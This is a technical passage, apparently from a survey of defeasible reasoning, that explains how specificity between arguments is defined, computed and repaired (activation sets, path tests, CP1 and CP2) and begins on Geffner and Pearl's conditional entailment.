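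To answer a query, the system builds a dialectical tree. The root is an argument for the query, and the children of each argument are its defeaters. The system then works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has no defeaters in the tree, so it stands. Any other argument stands if all of its children fall, and otherwise it falls. A conclusion has a warrant if some argument for it stands at the root of its tree. The answer to a query is "yes" if the statement has a warrant, "no" if its negation has one, "undecided" if neither does, and "unknown" if the program doesn't contain the statement.

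For Diego, the player argument is at the root. The libero argument properly defeats it, and the eager argument properly defeats the libero argument. Nothing defeats the eager argument, so the libero argument is defeated, the player argument is reinstated, and the answer is that Diego kicks. Without the fact that he is eager, there is no eager argument, and the answer is that he doesn't kick.

### Restrictions on the tree

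Without further restrictions, a branch of the tree could go on forever. García and Simari give an example of two arguments that are proper defeaters of each other, because each is strictly more specific than the part of the other that it attacks. They therefore require every branch to be finite and forbid an argument, or any part of it, from reappearing later in the same branch. Arguments on the same side of a branch must also be consistent with each other.

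A further rule is that only a proper defeater may answer a blocking defeater. García and Simari illustrate it with Hobbes, who is a tiger, a baby and a pet. Tigers are normally dangerous, but babies and pets normally aren't. The baby argument and the tiger argument block each other. If the pet argument could then block the tiger argument, Hobbes would count as harmless simply because two arguments support that conclusion and only one opposes it. Under the rule, whether Hobbes is dangerous stays undecided.

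The same rule has a more debatable effect on García and Simari's version of the Nixon example, in which Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. He lives in Chicago, where people normally have a gun but pacifists normally don't. The argument that he has no gun is more precise, so it defeats the argument that he has one. However, it relies on the claim that he is a pacifist, which the Republican argument blocks. The rule doesn't allow the Quaker argument to be used in reply, so the argument that he has no gun is defeated and the system concludes that he has one.

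García and Simari consider it an advantage that the indecision about his pacifism doesn't affect the conclusion about the gun. Several other systems accept neither conclusion, which seems more cautious, since the arguments for and against his being a pacifist are equally good.

The restrictions also matter for Poole's combined example about Fred and Edna. Suppose g2 is the negation of g1, so that the two combined arguments conflict. "Fred is not employed" and "Edna does not fly" each have a warrant, because the indirect arguments against them are less specific. Together they strictly imply g1. But the combined argument for g2 is a blocking defeater of the combined argument for g1, since the two are incomparable. The obvious reply is to attack the argument for g2 at the claim that Fred is employed, but that reply is already part of the argument for g1, so the restrictions don't allow it to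 be used again.

The system therefore accepts both statements from which g1 follows but leaves g1 undecided. The tree does not fix this failure of the specificity relation.

The tree doesn't require specificity. García and Simari let the programmer replace it with priorities between rules, and they suggest trying specificity first and using the priorities only when specificity doesn't decide between two arguments.

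### Why every default needs a condition

A presumption is a default that gives a defeasible reason to believe something without requiring any conditions. Both papers leave presumptions out of the basic language because including them interferes with comparing arguments.

García and Simari show this with a fact f and a presumption p. One default leads from f to ¬a, and another leads from f and p to a. The argument for a uses more information, so it ought to win. But that argument already includes p, so f alone activates both arguments. García and Simari call the two arguments incomparable, but each is at least as specific as the other, so in the terms used here they are tied.

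The problem is worse if both arguments rest only on presumptions. Every situation, even the empty one, then activates both, and the definition can't distinguish them however many presumptions each uses. If every default has a condition, an argument that uses defaults needs input to activate it, so the definition can compare arguments by the situations that activate them.

The definition handles some cases involving presumptions correctly. If one argument rests on a fact and the other only on a presumption, the definition prefers the one with the fact. García and Simari suggest making this preference an explicit rule in an extended version of the language, so that arguments based on facts always beat arguments based on presumptions.

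## How is specificity computed?

The definition in defeasible logic programming covers every subset of the statements that the whole program can derive. A program that derives n statements has 2ⁿ such subsets. The football program derives nine statements about Diego and Oli, which makes 512 subsets. The definition includes the four statements about Oli, although they can't affect a comparison of two arguments about Diego. Each additional goalie would add four statements and multiply the number of subsets by 16.

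Stolzenburg and colleagues reduce this work by building the relevant sets from the arguments. They can do this because adding statements to a situation never removes anything the rules derive from it. Suppose a situation H activates the first argument non-trivially. Then H contains a minimal set U that activates it. U also does so non-trivially, since the strict rules can't derive more from U than from H. If U activates the second argument, so does H, so we only need to test the minimal sets.

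### Building the activation sets

An argument contains only defaults, so we first add the strict rules that connect them. We start from a derivation tree, which has the conclusion at its root and, below each statement, the conditions of the rule that produced it. The rules in this tree, without the facts, form a completion of the argument. We leave out the facts because an activation set will take their place.

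Suppose a program has the facts c and d and these rules:

- a ⇒ h
- d ⇒ b
- b ∧ c → a

The argument for h consists of the single default, and its completion contains all three rules. Stolzenburg and colleagues define an "activation set" as a smallest set of statements from which the conclusion follows using the completion. An activation set is trivial if the conclusion follows from it using the strict rules alone, and non-trivial otherwise.

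Their algorithm works backwards from the conclusion. It keeps a stack of sets to process, which at first holds only {h}, marked as trivial. It then repeats four steps until the stack is empty:

1. Take the top set off the stack, and add it to the results if its mark is "non-trivial".
2. For each statement in the set that is the conclusion of a rule in the completion, make a new set in which the rule's conditions replace the statement.
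3. Mark the new set as trivial if the old set was trivial and the rule is strict. Otherwise mark it as non-trivial.
4. Put the new set on top of the stack, unless the algorithm has already expanded it.

For the argument for h, the run looks like this:

| Set taken off the stack | Mark | Replacement | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| {h} | trivial | a for h (strict rule) | {a} |
| {a} | trivial | b and c for a (default) | {b, c} |
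| {b, c} | non-trivial | d for b (strict rule) | {d, c} |
| {d, c} | non-trivial | none | none |

The algorithm returns {b, c} and {d, c}. The sets {h} and {a} are trivial because the step from a to h is strict, so a situation that already contains a doesn't need the default. Once the algorithm has used the default, it marks every later set as non-trivial, including {d, c}, even though the last step used a strict rule.

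### Using the sets to compare arguments

Argument A is strictly more specific than argument B if every non-trivial activation set of A also activates B, and at least one non-trivial activation set of B doesn't activate A. We may use all the program's strict rules in these tests.

For Diego, the libero argument has one non-trivial activation set, "Diego is a libero". The player argument has two, "Diego is a player" and "Diego is a libero", because its completion includes the strict rule that liberos are players. These are the two situations that decided the comparison in the last section, and testing them replaces testing all 512 sets.

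An argument can have several completions, because different strict rules may connect the same defaults. Suppose the facts are p, c and d, a default leads from p to x, and two strict rules lead to h, one from x and c and the other from x and d. The completion with the first strict rule gives the non-trivial activation set {p, c}, and the completion with the second gives {p, d}. Suppose also that a rival argument uses a default from p and c to ¬h. The set {p, d} activates the argument for h but not its rival, so the rival is strictly more specific. If we used only the first completion, the two arguments would look tied, since both would need p and c. Stolzenburg and colleagues therefore collect the activation sets from all completions before they compare the arguments.

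The marks in the algorithm are a shortcut. By definition, a set is trivial if the strict rules derive the conclusion from it by any route, but the algorithm only records whether its own route used a default. The difference can change a verdict, as we can see from a small constructed program with the facts p and s:

- p → q
- q ∧ s ⇒ r
- q ∧ r ⇒ h
- p ∧ r ⇒ h
- p ∧ s → ¬h

The first default is the argument for h, and the last one is the argument for ¬h. Working backwards from h, the algorithm reaches {q, r} and then replaces q with p, which gives {p, r}. It marks this set as non-trivial because the replacement used a default. But the strict rule from p and r to h makes the set trivial, so the set should not count. Only situations containing both p and s should count for either argument, and the arguments are tied. Because the algorithm counts {p, r} for h, and this set doesn't activate the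 argument for ¬h, the argument for ¬h appears strictly more specific. An implementation can avoid the error by checking each set against the strict rules before returning it.

### Defaults that belong to neither argument

The completions so far have used only the argument's own defaults, but Stolzenburg and colleagues show that these aren't always enough to reproduce the original definition. Their example is the program from the last section in which the situation {d, f} made the arguments for x and ¬x incomparable. This situation activates the argument for x through the default d → a and the strict rule a ∧ f ⇒ x. It is permitted only because the program can derive f with the default b → f, which belongs to neither argument. If we delete that default, f is no longer among the statements under consideration, and the argument for x becomes strictly more specific.

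A default outside both arguments can change which one wins, so a program that follows the definition can't simply reuse the stored result of a comparison after someone adds a rule elsewhere.

To find sets such as {d, f}, Stolzenburg and colleagues start with derivation trees that may use any default in the program, then prune them. Wherever a default from outside the argument produced a statement, they delete everything below that statement and keep it as a leaf. For example, one tree derives x from a and f by the strict rule, a from d, and f from b. The argument contains the default from d to a but not the one from b to f, so they delete b and keep f as a leaf. The completion from this pruned tree contains the strict rule and the default from d to a, and the algorithm then finds {d, f}.

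Their Theorem 20 states that comparing arguments by activation sets is equivalent to the original definition when the completions come from pruned trees. The proof starts with a situation that activates an argument non-trivially and the derivation that this situation makes possible. The program can derive every statement in the situation, so we can extend the derivation down to the program's facts. Pruning the extended tree gives a completion, and the situation contains one of that completion's non-trivial activation sets. Conversely, every such set is itself a situation covered by the original definition.

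Pruning takes a lot of computation because the program must search all its rules for derivations. Stolzenburg and colleagues therefore offer a simpler completion, which allows only trees built from strict rules and the argument's own defaults. The set {d, f} then never appears, and the argument for x wins. Their DLP system, which Alejandro García described in his 1997 master's thesis, uses this completion.

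The implementation and the definition can therefore give different results. In this example the implementation gives the better answer, which is also the one Poole's original wording gives. However, Theorem 20 covers only the version with pruning, so we can't assume that a result from the system also follows from the definition.

### Comparing paths

Stolzenburg and colleagues also describe a test that does without activation sets and compares the derivation trees directly. A path consists of the statements on one branch of a tree, from a leaf upwards, leaving out the conclusion at the root. The trees for the three arguments about Diego have these paths:

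| Argument | Paths |
|---|---|
| Libero argument | {libero} |
| Player argument | {player, libero} |
| Eager argument | {libero} and {eager} |

The first tree passes the test against the second if every path of the second tree contains some path of the first. The path of the player argument contains {libero}, so the libero argument passes against it. The reverse fails because {libero} doesn't contain "player". The eager argument passes against the libero argument, but not vice versa, because {eager} contains no path of the libero argument. These results match the earlier ones.

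If a situation supplies a statement, we don't need anything below that statement in the derivation tree. A situation therefore activates an argument if it supplies at least one statement on every path of the argument's tree. The test works because, when every path of the second tree contains a whole path of the first, any situation that supplies a statement on every path of the first tree also supplies one on every path of the second.

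An argument may have several trees. For it to pass against another argument, each of its pruned trees must pass against at least one pruned tree of the other. By Theorem 25, an argument that passes is at least as specific as the other under the original definition. If the program has no strict rules, the converse also holds. Without strict rules, a minimal argument has exactly one tree because it contains at most one default for each statement.

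Fred's example has no strict rules, so the path test is enough to compare the two arguments, and only the direct argument passes. The direct argument has the path {student}, and the indirect argument has {adult, student}, which is longer because of the intermediate claim.

Intermediate claims can also make a comparison fail when one argument uses more information than the other. In an example by Wirth and Stolzenburg, the facts are a and b. One argument derives c₁ from a and b, and then d from c₁. The other derives c₂ from a alone, and then ¬d from c₂. All the steps are defaults. Every path of the first argument contains c₁ and every path of the second contains c₂, so neither passes against the other, and the arguments are incomparable under a Poole-type relation.

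### Where the path test fails

With strict rules in the program, an argument can be more specific without passing the path test. Stolzenburg and colleagues give this example, with the facts a and c:

- c → b
- a ∧ b → x
- a → d
- c ∧ d → ¬x
- b ∧ d ⇒ ¬x

The argument for x uses the first two defaults, and the argument for ¬x uses the next two. The non-trivial activation sets for x are {a, b} and {a, c}. Both activate the argument for ¬x, because a gives d, and then either b or c is enough to reach ¬x. So the argument for x is at least as specific as the argument for ¬x.

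But we derive ¬x from the two sets by different rules. We need the strict rule for {a, b} and the default from c and d for {a, c}. The path test requires a single tree for ¬x that covers both situations, and no such tree exists. The argument for x has the paths {a} and {b, c}. One tree for ¬x has the path {c} and the other has the path {b}, and neither contains a path of the argument for x.

The path test misses a preference in this program, since the argument for x is strictly more specific by the definition. The test can also produce a false preference. If we add the condition a to both rules for ¬x, the two arguments are tied by the definition, but the test makes the argument for ¬x strictly more specific because that argument now passes and the argument for x still fails. Theorem 25 guarantees only what follows from passing the test, and a strict preference also depends on the other argument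 failing it. An argument can fail the test even when it is at least as specific by the definition. Strict preferences computed from paths are therefore reliable only when there are no strict rules.

### How the cost grows

Specificity is easiest to compute when a program has no strict rules and every default has a single condition. Each argument is then a single chain, and comparing two arguments takes one subset test. Stolzenburg and colleagues conclude that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. They point out that the chains, drawn together in one graph, resemble an inheritance network, for which the corresponding properties can also be tested in polynomial time.

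If defaults can have several conditions, the trees branch. Wirth and Stolzenburg estimate that comparing the paths of two trees takes at most on the order of n³ steps, where n is the total number of nodes. Without strict rules, each argument has only one tree, so this bound applies to the whole comparison once we have the trees.

Strict rules add more trees. Suppose a default has k conditions and two strict rules lead to each condition. Each condition can be derived by either of its rules, so there are 2ᵏ trees, or more than a million for twenty conditions. The path test has to consider all of them, so Wirth and Stolzenburg describe its overall complexity as exponential.

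Activation sets don't remove the exponential growth either. If a default has k conditions and a further rule leads to each of them, we can keep or replace each condition, so the algorithm returns 2ᵏ sets. Stolzenburg and colleagues say that activation sets are easy to compute by going through the completed argument once, which holds for a chain like the one for h. The simpler completion is still an improvement because its exponent depends on the size of the argument, while the exponent under the original definition depends on everything the program derives, including statements about other players.

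These figures all describe particular procedures, and neither article proves that a faster one is impossible. The count of 2ⁿ sets and the algorithm both assume that there are finitely many statements. Stolzenburg and colleagues ensure this by excluding function symbols, which would let a program build endless new names such as "the father of the father of Diego". Wirth and Stolzenburg allow function symbols, but say they don't know how to decide any of the Poole-type relations in general without restricting the rules to a finite set of instances.

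### A cheaper version for programs without strict rules

Observation-based defeasible logic programming is a variant of DeLP for agents that must respond to a changing environment. Its programs contain defaults and observations, which serve as facts, but no strict rules. Capobianco and Chesñevar (2004) proposed a version of specificity that is faster to compute for such programs in *Characterizing defeat in observation-based defeasible logic programming*. Capobianco, Chesñevar and Simari proved that this version is equivalent to the standard one in *Analyzing the Defeat Relation in Observation-based Defeasible Logic Programming*.

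To compute specificity, we can test situations built from the statements that occur in the argument instead of all the statements that the whole program derives. An argument's defaults can use only statements that occur in them, so if we remove every other statement from a situation, the smaller set still activates the argument. If this smaller set also activates the rival argument, then so does the original situation, and we don't need to test the original separately.

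In one example, a company assesses its employees. John performs poorly and is sick, and Peter performs well but is unruly. People who perform poorly are normally not responsible workers, but those who perform poorly while sick normally are. Further defaults use these judgements to support suspending or not suspending an employee. The program derives eleven statements about the two men, which have 2,048 subsets. The argument that John is responsible contains three statements and the argument that he isn't contains two, so twelve subsets are enough to compare them in both directions. The argument that he is responsible, which includes his sickness, is strictly more specific.

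The printed definition needs a correction. To show that the first argument is strictly more specific, we need a situation that activates only the second. In the condition that Capobianco and colleagues print, this situation must come from the statements of the first argument. In the equivalent formulation in their proof, it comes from the statements of the second, which must be what they mean. In Fred's example, the direct argument wins because "Fred is an adult" activates only the indirect one. But "adult" doesn't occur in the direct argument, so with the printed condition we would never find this situation, and the direct argument would no longer be strictly more specific.

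The proof doesn't carry over to programs with strict rules. In the program with x and ¬x, the statement f occurs in none of the defaults of the argument for x, but the strict rule from a and f to x makes f relevant. This problem doesn't arise in programs without strict rules, and Theorem 25 further reduces the computation for them. The faster version still checks every subset of an argument's statements, while the path test gives the same result by comparing two trees.

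Only testing can show how much this matters in practice. In *A review of current defeasible reasoning implementations*, Bryant and Krause surveyed fifteen systems in 2008 and complained that researchers tended to analyse only theoretical worst cases, which may reveal little about how an algorithm performs on real problems. They also found that many developers kept their code hidden, which prevented others from checking or extending it. Their complaint applies to the methods described here, because Stolzenburg and colleagues and Capobianco and colleagues both say their versions need less computation, but neither group reports running times. The arguments in their examples contain only a handful of statements, and even the exponential procedures are fast on arguments of that size.

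## Is the relation transitive, and can it be repaired?

We expect specificity to be transitive, meaning that if one argument is more specific than a second, and the second is more specific than a third, then the first is more specific than the third. Wirth and Stolzenburg consider this property indispensable in practice. When a new argument beats the current favourite, a reasoner should not have to compare it with every argument the favourite has already beaten. Lemma 2.23 of Simari and Loui's 1992 article, which states that the relation is transitive, is false, although other researchers seem to have taken transitivity for granted.

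### A chain that breaks

In their 2013 report, Wirth and Stolzenburg prove this with a small program about beer, wine and vodka. Neutral letters are safer here, because nobody has intuitions about them. The facts are h, s and x, and the rules are:

- p ⇒ k
- x → m
- s ∧ x → k
- h ∧ s ∧ x → p
- p → q

The argument for m uses the default from x, and the argument for k uses the default from s and x. The argument for q uses the last two defaults and derives p along the way. The whole program derives h, s, x, p, k, m and q, so a situation may contain any of these. As before, a situation counts for an argument only if the argument needs its defaults to reach its conclusion in that situation.

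1. **q against k.** The minimal situations that count for q are {h, s, x} and {p}. The first activates the argument for k because it contains s and x. The second does so because p strictly implies k. In the other direction, {s, x} activates the argument for k but not the one for q. So the argument for q is strictly more specific.
2. **k against m.** The only minimal situation that counts for k is {s, x}, which also activates the argument for m. But {x} activates only the argument for m, so the argument for k is strictly more specific.
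3. **q against m.** The situation {p} counts for q, but nothing leads from p to m. Since {x} activates the argument for m and not the one for q, the two are incomparable.

The trouble comes from {p}. It passes the test against k only because the strict rule lets k follow from p without any default, which is also why it doesn't count for k. So we never test {p} against m until we compare q with m directly.

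We can't just delete the non-triviality condition. The situation {k} would then count as activating the argument for k but not the argument for m, so the preference in the second step would disappear.

The proof covers Poole's original wording, Simari and Loui's version, and a third version in which Wirth and Stolzenburg add that an argument whose conclusion needs defaults is never at least as specific as one whose conclusion doesn't. This addition removes the odd tie between the thirsty person's drink and beer, but it doesn't restore transitivity. The program contains no negation or contradiction, so neither can be the cause of the failure.

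Lemma 2.23 concerns a narrower relation, which holds only if one argument is strictly more specific than the other or the two are equally specific in Simari and Loui's narrow sense. The counterexample still refutes the lemma because the first two comparisons are strict preferences, which hold in the narrower relation too, and the third fails even under Poole's wording, the most permissive of the three versions.

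One might object that q, k and m don't contradict each other. Wirth and Stolzenburg suggest adding strict rules by which k and m imply another statement and q implies its negation. But the argument for q also derives p, and therefore k, so with these rules it contradicts itself. Wirth and Stolzenburg allow self-contradictory arguments, but defeasible logic programming doesn't.

A constructed variant avoids the difficulty. We keep the facts and the arguments for k and m, and replace the other rules with these:

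- h → r
- h → f
- r ∧ s ∧ x ⇒ q
- r ∧ f ⇒ q
- f ⇒ k

The argument for q is now the single default h → r, and the minimal situations that count for it are {h, s, x} and {h, f}. Both activate the argument for k, but {h, f} doesn't activate the argument for m, so transitivity fails as before. The argument for q no longer derives k, so strict rules can make q, k and m mutually exclusive without making any of the three arguments contradictory.

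### CP1

We could make the relation transitive by calling one argument more specific than another whenever a chain of comparisons leads from the first to the second. Wirth and Stolzenburg object that the new relation would keep the other faults of Poole's relation and have no intuitive motivation of its own. They also don't see how to compute it efficiently.

Their own repair, CP1, changes which situations we consider. Poole-type relations allow any statement that the program derives, even by defaults, which is how p got into the comparison. CP1 allows only statements that follow from the facts by strict rules. In the first program these are just h, s and x, which leaves the following situations:

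| Argument | Situations that activate it |
|---|---|
| q | {h, s, x} |
| k | {s, x}, {h, s, x} |
| m | {x}, {s, x}, {h, x}, {h, s, x} |

Each row includes the situations in the row above, so the argument for q is now more specific than both of the others.

CP1 also changes what it takes to activate an argument. As before, we start from the situation and apply the general knowledge and the argument's own defaults. After that, we may use all the facts of the case and the strict rules to complete the derivation.

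With activation understood this way, an argument A is at least as specific as an argument B under CP1 if one of these holds:

- The conclusion of A follows from the facts and strict rules alone.
- The conclusion of B does not follow from them alone, and every situation that activates A also activates B.

The non-triviality condition is no longer needed. If A's conclusion doesn't follow strictly from the facts, it can't follow strictly from statements that follow strictly from the facts. A's defaults are therefore needed in every situation that activates A.

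This makes transitivity easy to prove. Suppose A is at least as specific as B, and B is at least as specific as C. If A's conclusion follows strictly, A is at least as specific as C by the first clause. Otherwise, A is at least as specific as B by the second clause, so B's conclusion doesn't follow strictly either. B must then be at least as specific as C by the second clause too. Every situation that activates A activates B, and every situation that activates B activates C, so every situation that activates A activates C, and A is at least as specific as C by the second clause.

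The definition fails without its first clause. Suppose "emus do not fly" is a strict rule. The empty situation then activates the argument that Edna doesn't fly, because we may add the fact that she is an emu at the end. It doesn't activate the argument that she flies. Since every situation activates the argument that she doesn't fly, inclusion alone would make the argument that she flies strictly more specific, even though the opposing argument uses no defaults.

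### Should the facts come back in?

Wirth and Stolzenburg call the later use of facts an obviously appropriate correction. They argue that the defeasible part of an argument shouldn't become more specific just because a later, purely strict step uses another fact. They leave the reader to construct examples.

A constructed example makes the correction look less obvious. Fred is a student and lives in a town where a strict rule puts every resident who owns a bicycle on the town's register. Students normally own bicycles, but they normally aren't on the register.

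Under a Poole-type relation, the argument that Fred is on the register wins because it needs both his being a student and his living in the town, while the opposing argument needs only his being a student. Under CP1, his address doesn't count because only the strict step uses it, so the two arguments are tied. Yet his address seems relevant, since the reason students are usually missing from the register may be that most of them live elsewhere.

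This correction also complicates the relation between CP1 and the older definitions. Without it, any argument that is at least as specific as another under Wirth and Stolzenburg's third version of Poole's relation would also be at least as specific under CP1. They prove this for the corrected CP1 only under extra assumptions, for example that no strict rule has more than one condition. Where the result holds, CP1 can turn incomparability into a preference or a tie, and a preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference.

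Some of the new preferences are clear improvements. In the earlier program where the situation {d, f} made the arguments for x and ¬x incomparable, only a default supports f. CP1 therefore excludes this situation, and the argument that uses more facts wins, as it should.

### Combining arguments

The other serious failure occurred in Poole's combined example about Fred and Edna. Wirth and Stolzenburg require a specificity relation to be monotonic under conjunction. If each of two arguments is at least as specific as its rival, then the argument that combines the two should be at least as specific as the one that combines the rivals.

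The witness that caused the problem was "Fred is a student and Edna does not fly". CP1 excludes it because only a default supports "Edna does not fly". The strictly derivable statements are that Fred is a student and that Edna is an emu, and both combined arguments need both statements. The combined arguments are therefore tied under CP1, just as their halves are.

If "emus are birds" is made a strict rule, the statement that Edna is a bird becomes available. Together with "Fred is a student", it activates the argument for g2 but not the one for g1. The argument for g1 is then strictly more specific, as we would expect from combining a tie about Fred with a win about Edna. Under Poole's definition, the combined arguments are still incomparable.

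An exception arises when strict knowledge alone settles one half. Suppose "emus do not fly" is strict. The argument for g1 then needs only the input that Fred is a student, because we can add the fact about Edna at the end. The argument for g2 still needs some input about Edna for its default that birds fly. So the argument for g2 is strictly more specific, although one of its halves is tied and the other contradicts strict knowledge. Wirth and Stolzenburg accept such exceptions in order to always prefer strictly derived conclusions. Defeasible logic programming would not admit this argument for g2.

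They say that monotonicity obviously holds when defaults are needed on both halves, which they consider the most important case. It does hold if the halves can't help activate each other. In that case, a situation that activates the combination also activates each half, and therefore each rival half and the rival combination.

It can fail if one half supplies input to the other. Suppose we know that Edna is a bird and lives on the emu farm. Emus are strictly birds, and there are two pairs of conflicting defaults:

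- Birds normally nest in trees, and birds normally don't.
- Animals on the farm are normally emus, and animals on the farm normally aren't.

The two arguments in each pair are tied. We combine "Edna is an emu" with "Edna nests in trees", and combine the two opposite claims in the same way. "Edna lives on the farm" is enough to activate the first combination, because she is then an emu, therefore a bird, and so nests in trees. The second combination also needs the input that she is a bird. CP1 therefore makes the second combination strictly more specific, even though the arguments in each pair are tied. So CP1 repairs Poole's example, but the general claim needs a further condition.

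### How far intuition supports CP1

Wirth and Stolzenburg present a series of examples as a test of CP1 against human intuition. They made the judgements themselves and report no experiment in which other people compared the arguments. Many of the examples use only letters, which makes it harder to tell what anyone's intuition would be.

One of them modifies Poole's combined example so that g1 is only the claim that Fred is not employed, while g2 is still the claim that Fred is employed and Edna flies. Every step towards these claims is a default. The argument for g2 needs facts about both Fred and Edna, and the argument for g1 needs only the fact about Fred. CP1 therefore makes the argument for g2 strictly more specific, so the argument that Fred is employed gains its advantage from a claim about Edna, who is an emu. When the example is written with letters instead of names, this looks like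 a sensible preference for the argument that uses more information.

Poole's definition leaves this pair incomparable because it also includes the situation in which Fred is employed and Edna is an emu, which activates only the argument for g2. CP1 excludes that situation, so it counts the additional input in an argument's favor whether or not that input bears on the disputed point.

### The tie between students and adults

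CP1 changes the verdict on whether Fred is employed. The only strictly derivable statement is that he is a student, and it activates both the direct argument that he isn't employed and the indirect one that he is. The two arguments are therefore tied under CP1, whereas Poole prefers the direct one. Wirth and Stolzenburg report that this change has been the main obstacle to acceptance of their relations. Some researchers are so used to the old preference that they consider it essential.

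Wirth and Stolzenburg argue for the tie from their convention that a strict rule written without its converse leads to a wider class. This convention justifies preferring the "more concise" argument only for strict rules, because someone who writes a default such as "students are normally adults" doesn't claim that one class includes the other. They add that a default equivalence might not be appropriate, and that their rule language cannot express one.

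Adding "adults are normally students" to express the equivalence wouldn't affect the comparison, because we test the direct argument using only its own defaults. The absence of that default is therefore uninformative, unlike the absence of a strict converse.

They also suspect that other preferences, such as a liking for shorter derivations, influence people's judgement in this example. Using CP1 first and breaking ties by the length of the longest chain of defaults restores the old preference for the direct argument, but it also makes the result depend on how finely the author divides the rules. If we replace "students are normally not employed" with two defaults that pass through "busy", the chains have equal length and the tie returns. The same change removes Poole's preference, because "busy" and "adult" then each give one side a witness.

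A defender of Poole could reply that the three defaults are enough to show which class is wider, without a strict rule, if we read "normally" as "nearly always". Suppose at least 95% of students are adults and at most 5% of students are employed. Then at least 90% of students are adults without a job. If at least 90% of adults are employed, these students must be among the remaining 10%, so there can be at most one student for every nine adults. Students are then a small and unusual group among adults, and the rule about adults is a poor guide to them.

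This is a good reason to prefer the direct argument about Fred, but it depends on reading defaults as statements about frequency, which neither definition requires. It also needs a direct default about students. If the argument against employment passes through "busy", we know only that most students are busy and that most busy people have no job. We can't infer from this how many students have a job, so the calculation can't be done and supports neither side.

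Wirth and Stolzenburg also point out that the example is unstable. If "students are adults" becomes strict, the direct argument is more specific under CP1, as it is under Poole's criterion. The same happens under CP1 if we instead learn as a separate fact that Fred is an adult, because that fact now activates only the two-step argument. They take this as a warning against relying on the example. A critic could count this against CP1, since the tie disappears when we learn something we already expected.

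### CP2 and immediate activation sets

CP1 reduces the work of comparing arguments. The football program derives nine statements, six of them strictly, so a direct test covers 64 situations instead of 512. The comparison also no longer requires a search for defaults outside the two arguments, so it doesn't need pruned trees. This reduction is still not enough, because the number of situations doubles with every additional strictly derivable statement.

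CP2 reduces the number of sets further. Working backwards from the conclusion, we stop on each branch as soon as we reach a statement that follows strictly from the facts. The statements that supply the argument's defaults at these stopping points form an immediate activation set. For the argument that Edna flies, we stop at "Edna is a bird". We don't continue to "Edna is an emu", although that statement would activate the argument too. Each derivation tree gives one immediate activation set.

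Under CP2, one argument is at least as specific as another if, from each of its immediate activation sets, we can use the general knowledge to derive an immediate activation set of the other. The emu argument has the set {emu}, from which we can derive {bird}, so it is at least as specific as the bird argument, but not vice versa. Without the derivation step, the two arguments would be incomparable, because {emu} and {bird} are different sets. As in CP1, an argument whose conclusion follows strictly is at least as specific as any other. Wirth and Stolzenburg prove that CP2 is transitive.

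CP1 and CP2 agree on all the examples in their article except one, which was built to show the difference. The same difference appears when "Fred is an adult" is a fact. In the two-step argument that he is employed, the default from "student" to "adult" then derives something we already know. Under CP1, "Fred is a student" is still an activation set for this argument, so the direct argument wins. Under CP2, activation stops at "adult", and the two arguments are incomparable. Defeasible logic programming would exclude the two-step argument anyway, because it contains an unnecessary default. Without that default, the arguments are incomparable under CP1 too.

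CP2 gives a better result for the combination about the emu farm. Since we already know that Edna is a bird, the procedure stops there instead of deriving it again from her being an emu. Both combinations then need "bird" and "farm", so they are tied, as their halves are.

### A workaround for larger programs

A program can stop at the right place only if it can determine which statements do not follow strictly from the facts, and no procedure can always do this when the rules are unrestricted. Even with such a procedure, a backwards search might go past a stopping point. Wirth and Stolzenburg show this with a query for individuals that fly. The search goes from "y flies" to "y is a bird" and on to "y is an emu", and only then finds that y is Edna. By then it has passed "Edna is a bird", where it should have stopped. Their procedure detects the mistake and prints "breach" to warn that it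 may have missed a set. They know of no method that decides CP2 for every program.

For practical use, they suggest running an ordinary proof search for a limited time, keeping the derivation trees it finds, and treating the rule instances in those trees, with all individuals fixed, as the whole program. Because there are finitely many instances, one can compute in advance what follows strictly, and the backwards search can no longer miss a stopping point. The search must also abandon any branch on which a statement repeats, or it might never finish.

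The worst case is still exponential. Wirth and Stolzenburg estimate it as on the order of mⁿ steps, where n is the number of different conclusions in the rules and m is the largest total number of conditions in the rules for any one conclusion. Their Prolog program handles all of the article's tiny examples without noticeable delay, but they report no tests on larger ones.

The workaround can also change the result of the comparison. If the proof search runs out of time before finding a derivation, the comparison ignores the rule instances that only this derivation uses. An argument may then appear more specific because the search missed one of its activation sets. Wirth and Stolzenburg hope that such omissions will rarely matter in practice, but they can rule them out only for programs with finitely many rule instances.

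## How does conditional entailment derive priorities from defaults?

CP1 and CP2 still compare whole arguments. Geffner and Pearl (1992), in *Conditional Entailment*, instead order individual defaults by priority and use the order to decide which to give up when they can't all hold. The rules usually permit several orders, and Geffner and Pearl accept a conclusion only if it holds under all of them.

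### Penguins and red birds

The method combines two readings of a default, each of which handles one kind of case badly. Geffner, whose 1992 book develops the same theory, calls them conditional and extensional. On the conditional reading, "birds normally fly" means flying is very likely when all we know about something is that it is a bird. On the extensional reading, which is close to Poole's, the default is an assumption we may add to any case where it causes no contradiction.

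Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases*, express the conditional reading with ranks. They give every complete description of a situation a rank, which is a number starting from 0 that measures how surprising the situation would be. A claim has the rank of the least surprising situation in which it is true. A ranking fits the default that birds fly if "a bird that flies" has a lower rank than "a bird that does not fly". Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996) treat such ranks as orders of magnitude of probability, so a situation one rank higher is far less likely.

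The most cautious conditional method, ε-entailment, accepts only what holds in every ranking that fits all the rules. It correctly concludes that Edna doesn't fly, because any ranking that fits the default about emus makes a flying emu more surprising than one that doesn't fly. Adding that she is a bird doesn't change this conclusion, since all emus are birds.

But ε-entailment can't conclude that a red bird flies. The following ranking shows why:

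| | Flies | Does not fly |
|---|---|---|
| Bird that is not red | 0 | 1 |
| Red bird | 2 | 1 |

The least surprising flying bird has rank 0 and the least surprising non-flying bird has rank 1, so this ranking fits "birds normally fly". Among red birds, however, not flying is less surprising than flying. The rules allow this ranking, even though whoever wrote them had no reason to think that color matters.

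The extensional reading handles red birds, since we can assume that the default applies and nothing contradicts that assumption. But without a further criterion, it doesn't determine what to conclude about Edna, since we may assume either of her two defaults. Geffner and Pearl keep the extensional treatment of assumptions and use the conditional reading only to determine which assumptions take priority.

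### Which priority orders are admissible?

In Geffner and Pearl's encoding, every default carries an explicit assumption that it applies in a given case. As Dung and Son describe it, the default bird(x) → flies(x) becomes the strict rule bird(x) ∧ δ(x) ⇒ flies(x), and a second default leads from bird(x) to the assumption δ(x). Rejecting δ(edna) means treating Edna as an exception to the rule about birds. Eiter and Lukasiewicz leave out the extra symbols and order the defaults themselves, which gives a shorter definition.

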